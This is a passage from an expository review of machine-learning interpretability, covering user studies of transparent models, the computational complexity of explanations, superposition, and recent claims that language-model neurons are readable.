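In *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, Schug (2026) trained language models of up to 4 billion parameters with a related design. They predicted text at least as well as ordinary models given the same computation. For each token, the network selects a few neurons that only multiply and add, so once the selection is known, the rest of the block is linear. Schug examined readability only in a four-layer model trained on children's stories, so the paper does not show that people can read the larger ones. In the small model, the neurons selected for "dog" resembled those selected for other animals, but those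 selected for "wore" did not closely match those for any word with a related meaning.

Ordinary models may also be less tangled than the designers of sparse models assume. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that circuits made of a dense model's own neurons can be as sparse as those made of features from sparse autoencoders, which are applied after training to rewrite hidden states as sums of a few learned features. If so, part of the advantage of sparse training may depend on how researchers look for circuits in the dense models used for comparison.

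## Do people understand and use transparent models better?

The number of terms, leaves or circuit edges in a model is only an indirect sign of whether people can understand it. User studies test this directly, mostly by asking participants to predict the model's output, notice its errors or make decisions with its help. Good results on one of these tasks don't guarantee the same on the others. For example, someone who can add up a lender's scorecard correctly may still overlook that a missing record lowers the predicted risk.

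### Apartment prices with and without the formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, studied all three tasks in four experiments with 3,800 online participants. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. The two-feature model was, in dollars,

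$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

For an apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet, it predicts $840,000. The eight-feature model kept these numbers and added weights for six other features, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway. All participants saw all eight facts about each apartment. The researchers chose the ordinary apartments so that both models gave the same rounded prediction, so any difference in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

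The first experiment had 1,250 participants. After ten practice apartments, they guessed what the model would predict for a new one, saw its actual prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. A fifth group had no model. The table shows average results for ten ordinary apartments, in thousands of dollars:

| Model shown | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance between own estimate and model's | Error in estimating the price |
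|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible weights | 132 | 155 | 233 |
| Two features, hidden weights | 206 | 144 | 232 |
| Eight features, visible weights | 261 | 164 | 248 |
| Eight features, hidden weights | 239 | 151 | 234 |
| No model | – | – | 331 |

Seeing the weights of the two-feature model made people's guesses about its output 36% more accurate but did not improve their price estimates. People who saw all eight weights had the largest errors of the four groups with a model. Having any model helped a great deal, but participants would have done better to accept the model's predictions than to adjust them, because the model alone would have been wrong by only about $170,000 on average.

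The last two apartments were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model valued it at about 1.5 million dollars, almost certainly far too much, because it added 350,000 dollars per bathroom. Participants who could see the model's weights lowered this to only about 1.43 million on average, while those who couldn't lowered it to about 1.3 million. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same results.

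The other two experiments investigated why visible weights had made the model's errors harder to correct. The effect disappeared when 1,000 new participants estimated every price before seeing the model. In the final experiment, 800 participants used only the two-feature model, and some saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again kept people closer to the model's excessive predictions when there was no warning, but made no significant difference when there was one.

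Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartment itself. Distraction is a better explanation than their other suspicion, that guessing the model's output first pulled people's estimates towards it. The problem still appeared in the final experiment, which left out the guessing step.

The participants were members of the public doing one task with one kind of model, and experts might do better. The researchers used the weights to design the unusual apartments, because they could see from the large value per bathroom where the model would fail. The formula was therefore useful for finding a flaw, even though it didn't help participants who were busy estimating prices.

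### Where working by hand breaks down

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested how much calculation people can manage. They asked 1,000 people to work out the yes-or-no output of a decision tree, a logistic regression and a tiny neural network, with step-by-step instructions for the arithmetic. The models had between two and five inputs. Participants then had to say what the output would be if one input changed slightly, without space to redo the calculation. The results cover the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had tried their best:

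| Model | Original output correct | Output after a change correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

For the neural network, answers about the changed input were not significantly better than guessing. Lipton was right that a person can work through a compact network, but many people get it wrong, and it sometimes took them more than 30 minutes.

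Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer needs for each prediction. A tree needs three for each test on the path plus two more, so a path with five tests takes 17. People took longer when there were more operations, for all three kinds of model. Their accuracy clearly fell as operations increased only for trees, perhaps because the other models covered a narrower range of sizes.

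Participants consistently failed with the largest networks, so the researchers suggested that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations. A tree would reach that number with a path of 33 tests. But none of the trees or regressions in the study were that large, so the networks' structure may have caused the difficulty rather than the number of operations.

Factors other than the number of steps also slow people down. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote short sets of rules for recommending food or medicine to imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. One rule might recommend spices if an alien is calm. They varied the number of rules, the length of each rule, the number of newly defined concepts and how often conditions were repeated.

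New concepts slowed people most, adding about six seconds each to an answer, compared with about one second for each extra line. Repeating a condition had no significant effect. Surprisingly, people were 8 to 13 seconds faster when a rule spelled out a combination of conditions in full than when it used a name defined elsewhere. Models that shorten their explanations by introducing named concepts may therefore make them slower to follow, although a familiar term like "black wings" needs less looking up than an invented one.

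None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. That may be because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed and excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of the 900 people they recruited. Participants were less accurate when judging the effect of a changed input than when predicting an output.

A model's layout can also matter. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans and colleagues, 2011) compared several formats for a credit-scoring task. According to Lage and colleagues, users preferred decision tables, which list combinations of conditions with their outcomes, and answered more accurately with them than with the other formats. A 1992 study of games found that users preferred trees to tables, so the best format probably depends on the task.

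*What makes classification trees comprehensible* points out that algorithms meant to produce comprehensible models usually just limit the models' complexity. For example, the penalty on leaves in the search for small trees can keep a tree short, but it doesn't account for unfamiliar concepts or a poor layout.

### Data scientists and additive models

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested whether data scientists, who should know better than the public what to look for in a model, could find faults with the help of an additive model's graphs. The team, which included Caruana, used 1994 census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. It first planted the kinds of problems that data scientists had said they met at work. For example, it changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as if someone had filled in missing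 values. This produced a spike in predicted income at 38.

The researchers then watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore the data and a model. Six had an additive model, and five had an ensemble of trees with SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides the credit for a prediction among the features. Only four of the 11 questioned the spike, and only one noticed that the data listed federal employees under three different names. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six issues but rated their confidence in understanding the graphs 5.6 out of 7. One user of the additive model said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided that it made sense.

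A survey of 197 data scientists had more mixed results. Those given the additive model read their graphs more accurately and with less mental effort than those given SHAP. Some participants in each group received graphs with rearranged labels, so that the least important features appeared the most important. This made people less confident in the model, and the additive model's users became more sceptical than SHAP's.

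But the false labels did not significantly change how people rated the model's readiness for use. About two thirds of people across all groups rated it on the ready side of the scale. Only 1.9% could accurately explain the scores on the graph for a single feature, and almost half misunderstood them completely. These figures combine both tools, so they don't show how many people misread the additive model. People with more experience of machine learning read the graphs better and were less willing to put the model into use.

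A readable curve can therefore show an error without anyone acting on it. The pneumonia team did catch such errors, but it already knew about the asthma problem and so had good reason to be suspicious. Kaur and colleagues recommend interactive tools that encourage people to stop and investigate. Their survey took about 44 minutes on average, and a data scientist who worked with the same model for weeks might notice more.

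### Single units in image networks

All these models were small enough to display on a screen, whereas people can examine only part of a large neural network at a time. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether such parts become easier to understand as networks grow. There was some reason to expect this, because a network with more units has less need to store several features in the same unit.

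Researchers compared nine image networks with between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units.

With ordinary photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the smallest in the study and almost ten years old at the time. The newest designs were slightly harder to interpret. Images generated to activate a unit as strongly as possible helped people less than photographs did for every network where the researchers tested them.

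Even 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new images were the most extreme available. When the researchers repeated the test on two networks with less extreme images, starting with ones at the 99th percentile of activation, accuracy fell sharply with photographs as examples and was close to chance with generated images. People had learned to recognise what activates a unit most, but not how it behaves in general.

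This study provides little evidence about today's much larger networks, and it treats each unit as representing one feature. Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that networks would become readable only if designers aimed for it. The neurons in Korznikov and colleagues' small sparse transformer were much easier to describe than an ordinary model's, which supports this conclusion, but the test used another language model as the reader instead of a person.

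### AI systems as readers

Cost is one reason to replace human readers. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They published their data partly to help others develop automatic tests that agree with human judgments.

AI readers could help most with models whose parts are each readable but too numerous for a person to check. If an AI system examined all 4,456 graphs in the hospital readmission model and flagged 5% as suspicious, a doctor spending ten seconds on each flagged graph would need about 37 minutes, instead of more than 12 hours for the full set. The system could be useful without being perfect, given that only four of 11 data scientists questioned the spike at age 38. But it could also accept a strange curve as plausible, as the other seven did, so researchers should test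 it with planted errors in the same way.

A model's parts remain ambiguous even when an AI reads them. A system with medical knowledge might guess why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients, but it couldn't confirm the cause from the curve. It also couldn't recognise a suppressor variable from its weight alone.

Unlabelled parts are harder still. In Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test of single weights, the results depended heavily on which language model wrote the explanations. A low score may therefore mean either that the tested model is hard to interpret or that the language model explaining it did so badly.

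Simulatability also loses its meaning if the reader can be a machine, because a computer can work through any model it can run, including a black box. People still need the AI reader to give them an account that is short enough to follow and accurate enough to use. That account is a post-hoc explanation even if the model is transparent by design, so it is also subject to the limits that Suzuki and Wang proved.

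People can still test specific claims in the account. If an AI system had found OpenAI's bracket circuit, for example, the researchers could have tested the predicted failures in the same way.

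## Why does readability fade as models grow?

Five things could make a model harder to read as it grows. It may have too many parts to keep in mind, its inputs may be learned quantities, its parts may change one another's effects, training may send information through any unlabelled path, and many models may fit the data equally well. These causes often occur together, so the most useful examples are those in which one changes and little else does.

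Size alone can make a whole model unreadable. Google's advertising model used the same kind of formula as the loan card, but with billions of weights instead of a handful. An engineer could still check any single prediction, because few features were non-zero at once.

A short model is readable only if people know what its inputs stand for. Wong and colleagues gave an image network a sparse last layer that used only 20 to 30 features per class, but those features had no names. Inputs can be complex as long as a second expert can check them, as with the patterns in the seizure score.

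Interactions between a model's parts give a reader much more to learn. Twenty numbers are enough to describe 20 on-off parts that each add a fixed amount to the output. But if every combination of parts can have its own effect, there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, combinations to describe. This problem appeared on a small scale in the forest data, where an additive model needed triplets of features to come close to an unrestricted network.

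*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a more extreme example from language models. Hewitt trained two steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that change a model's behaviour when added to its hidden states. Each steered the model towards its own task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated one. Hewitt deliberately built the vectors to do this, so the example shows that parts can combine in this way but not how often they do.

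Concept bottleneck models can learn to encode information in their concept values beyond the concepts they name, which is called leakage. Rounding the values to yes or no removed most of the accuracy on PartImageNet, where the concepts don't contain enough information to identify the classes, but made little difference on birds, where the concepts are nearly sufficient. Leakage therefore seems to depend on how much information a task requires beyond the named concepts, and harder tasks usually require more.

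Even small models that perform equally well can differ in how they use a feature. Three additive models of re-arrest, for example, had almost the same accuracy but different curves for race. Growth makes such disagreement worse when it adds overlapping features, although more data can rule out some of the alternatives. People can still read each model, but the disagreement weakens the conclusions they can draw from it about the world.

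A similar ambiguity affects explanations of neural networks. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that common methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and stating how uncertain it is.

Of the five causes, only the number of parts follows directly from a model's size. The others depend more on the task and the data, so even a linear model with two weights can be misleading.

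### A million facts on a page

Some growth is unavoidable. Suppose a model has to store the birthplaces of a million people, each equally likely to come from any of 1,000 towns, and no birthplace gives a clue to another. There are $1000^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible sets of answers, and each needs a different description. Since $b$ bits allow only $2^b$ descriptions, a description that works for every possible set needs

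$$b \ge 1{,}000{,}000 \times \log_2 1000 \approx 9.97 \text{ million bits}$$

A page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, holds 24,000 bits, so the full description would take about 415 pages, whether the model is a tree, a formula or a neural network. By a standard result in information theory, a model that may be wrong about 10% of the people still needs about 8.5 million bits, or 354 pages.

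The argument applies only to facts that no rule connects. The sums of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 999 also make a table with a million entries, but the rule for addition fits in a few lines. A language model has to learn both rules and unconnected facts, and only the unconnected facts set a minimum length.

A long model can still be easy to search. In an alphabetical list of a million people, a reader can find any name with at most 20 comparisons, then read the entry and correct it without changing any other. Length therefore prevents people from reading the whole model quickly, but it doesn't by itself prevent them from reading the part behind one answer.

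### Which questions can a computer answer quickly?

A program can search a long model on a person's behalf, but some questions take far more work than looking up a name. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared how hard it is to answer four questions about models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. In this table, "fast" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means that no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists:

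| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of inputs to change to reverse the decision? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Do these inputs guarantee the decision, whatever the others are? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees it? | Hard | Fast | Harder still |
| With some inputs fixed, how many combinations of the rest lead to "yes"? | Fast | Hard | Hard |

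Suppose a lender gives 5 points for a steady job, 3 for savings, 2 for owning a home and 1 for a long credit history, and approves anyone with at least 6. An applicant with all four has 11 points. The job and savings together guarantee approval with 8 points, but the job alone doesn't. Losing the job would still leave enough points, 6, but losing the savings as well would leave only 3. By sorting the inputs by their points, a program can find which ones guarantee approval and which losses would reverse it.

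Sorting doesn't help with counting the combinations that lead to approval. Eight of the 16 do here, but with 60 inputs there are more than a billion billion combinations. If the points are small whole numbers, as in a scorecard, a program can count quickly by tallying how many combinations reach each total. This may be too slow for linear models with long decimal weights. Barceló and colleagues show that a program can still approximate the count quickly for those models, which is not generally possible for neural networks.

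Trees have the opposite strengths. A leaf that follows three tests covers one eighth of all combinations, so a program can count approvals by adding up the shares of the approval leaves. Finding the smallest set of features that guarantees a decision is hard, because the set has to rule out every leaf with a different decision, and several features may rule out the same leaf. The program that Izza and colleagues used to shorten tree paths avoids this problem by dropping unnecessary features one at a time. The remaining set contains nothing redundant, but a different set might be smaller.

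So neither trees nor linear models are best for every question, and neural networks are never easier than either. Barceló and colleagues also show that, under further assumptions, including a limit on the precision of the weights, finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

### Ensembles and additive models

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) extended this analysis to ensembles, in which several models vote, in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*. They found that an ensemble can be hard to explain even if every model in it is tiny, and even if it consists of just two linear models.

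Suppose a lender uses two linear scores that assign the same points, and approves an applicant only if one score is at least 1,000 and the other is at most 1,000. The applicant then needs a total of exactly 1,000. Checking either score alone is easy, but finding a set of numbers that adds up to an exact total is a well-known hard problem.

Tree ensembles are easier to explain when they have only a few trees. A program can try every way of choosing one leaf from each tree, which takes about $m^k$ steps for $k$ trees with $m$ leaves each. With 64 leaves per tree, three trees have 262,144 combinations, but 500 trees have about $10^{903}$. For this purpose, a few deep trees are better than many shallow ones. When the number of trees is fixed, this search makes four of the five kinds of explanation that Bassan and colleagues studied fast to compute. The exception is finding the smallest set of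 features that guarantees the prediction, which is already hard for a single tree.

*Additive Models Explained*, also led by Bassan, finds that the difficulty depends on the inputs as well as the curves. To find the smallest guarantee, a program needs the highest and lowest value of each curve. If a feature has only a few possible values, the program can try them all. For a continuous feature, it can calculate the extremes of a spline, but finding them for a neural network or a set of boosted trees can be hard. Dividing the feature into a limited number of ranges, as many additive models already do, removes this difficulty.

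It can be hard to tell whether a feature matters. In a spline model with continuous inputs, a feature is irrelevant to every decision only if its curve is zero everywhere. If the inputs can take only a limited set of values, a feature's contribution may vary without ever being large enough to change a decision, and confirming this can require checking a huge number of input combinations.

All these results concern the worst case, so they don't show how long a typical explanation takes. Izza and colleagues' program usually needed only a fraction of a second. The results also measure work for a computer rather than for a person. A program can count the approvals in a tree with a million leaves quickly relative to the tree's size, but nobody can read that tree. Conversely, a person can see roughly where a plotted neural curve peaks, even though proving the exact maximum may be hard. Barceló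 and colleagues don't present computational difficulty as the definitive measure of interpretability.

### Three features in two dimensions

Worst-case results apply to any network of a given kind, but researchers have also looked for causes in how trained networks store information. They call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. For years, their leading explanation for such neurons was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

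Suppose a network has only two numbers to represent three features. It can give the features directions that are 120 degrees apart:

| Active feature | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tree | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a feature, the network multiplies the current numbers by that feature's pair, adds the results and treats a negative total as zero. If only "car" is active, the total is 1 for "car" and −0.5 for each of the others, which becomes zero. If "cat" and "car" are both active, their numbers add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and each feature registers at half strength. If all three are active, their numbers cancel out and no feature registers. The scheme therefore works best when few features are active at once. With thousands of dimensions, a network can represent far more features than it has dimensions, as long as it can tolerate a little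 interference.

If each number is a neuron, neither neuron has a single meaning. A value of −0.5 in the first could indicate a car or a tree, and only the second neuron's value distinguishes them. Studying one neuron at a time would be confusing, although the features are clear in the two together. Sparse autoencoders try to recover such features after training.

The connections between features can also be misleading. In the example, anything that reads the "cat" direction also receives −0.5 from "car", although the two are unrelated. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that this problem would remain even with a perfect list of features. Two features that never occur together could still have a large weight between them, which a researcher might mistake for part of how the model works.

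Some neurons are mixed for reasons other than superposition. For example, two features in two neurons could have the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). There are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, but both neurons respond to both features. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes this and two other ways it can happen. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an older image network, directions combining many neurons gave more complete and more understandable explanations than single neurons did.

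### Are ordinary neurons readable after all?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence for superposition in neurons. The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the image network InceptionV1, responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

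Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames the network's design, which made its deep layers learn badly. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later design improvements intended to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a larger one might have separate neurons for different kinds. If networks mixed unrelated features when they ran out of space, the smallest versions should have had the most confusing neurons instead.

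Cammarata thinks that many of the apparently unrelated responses of neurons in language models developed from one original meaning. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's output) have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand 2% to 4%. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

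Cammarata calls his argument a "working hypothesis" and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak responses to include. Some contrary evidence comes from Zimmermann and colleagues' study of image networks with human participants, in which none of the newer networks had units that were easier to interpret than those of the oldest, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). Cammarata's retrained versions may well be clearer, but newer designs don't seem to guarantee that.

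In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in more detail on another Qwen model, a mixture of experts, which sends each token to only a few of its many blocks of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons, and another model used them to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage. Its predictions were right 95% of the time, although the comparison was with random text, which is fairly easy to rule out. Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

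A neuron may also seem to represent more unrelated concepts than it does because researchers study what activates it instead of how it affects the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that responds both to a question about a password-cracking program and to one about the Bible. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", which refers to the program John the Ripper in the first case and the Gospel writer in the second. They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts usually depended on many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

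Readable neurons and superposition could also exist in the same model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects networks to compress features in the hidden states that pass between layers, where space is scarcer, but not in the neurons. She thinks compressing features everywhere would create too much interference.

### How many neurons does a prediction need?

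Even perfectly clear neurons could be too numerous to follow. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 models with up to 35 billion parameters, asking how many neurons each needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. The table shows the results for the smallest and largest model in each family that doesn't use a mixture of experts:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
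|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, with the share falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, but the number of neurons needed still rose in every family. Reading 286,000 neuron descriptions for a single token would take more than three days at one per second.

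Tigges and colleagues left one block of neurons, which processes every token, fully switched on. Goodfire's figure of 7.8% excludes that block. With it included, inneratom-ai calculates that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. Both figures are for keeping the model's overall loss almost unchanged, which is a demanding standard. Understanding one particular behaviour may take far fewer neurons, and Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of ordinary neurons can be small.

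Other researchers are divided about how much Cammarata's essay changes. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because someone may recognise most of the parts in a machine without knowing how they work together.

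### Does readability need a special architecture?

If most neurons in ordinary models have clear meanings, designers may not need concept layers or sparse weights to create readable parts. Architecture would still matter, since Cammarata had to change InceptionV1's design to make its last layer readable. But designers had originally introduced those changes to improve learning, and readability improved as a side effect.

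The descriptions would still come from a post-hoc method. A neuron is part of the computation, but its label is a guess that someone has to test, as with the concepts that researchers name after training. Even when neurons are easy to interpret, the connections between them may not be. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could explain individual weights more often in a sparse model than in a comparable dense one. This suggests that sparse training makes it easier to trace how parts affect one another, even if ordinary neurons are easier to name than researchers once thought.

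The bracket circuit in OpenAI's sparse model let people predict wrong answers before seeing them. Most of the evidence that ordinary neurons are readable concerns when individual neurons respond and what they contribute. A direct comparison would test whether descriptions of ordinary neurons can also predict a model's mistakes. If they predicted new mistakes equally well, the extra computation that sparse training requires would be hard to justify.
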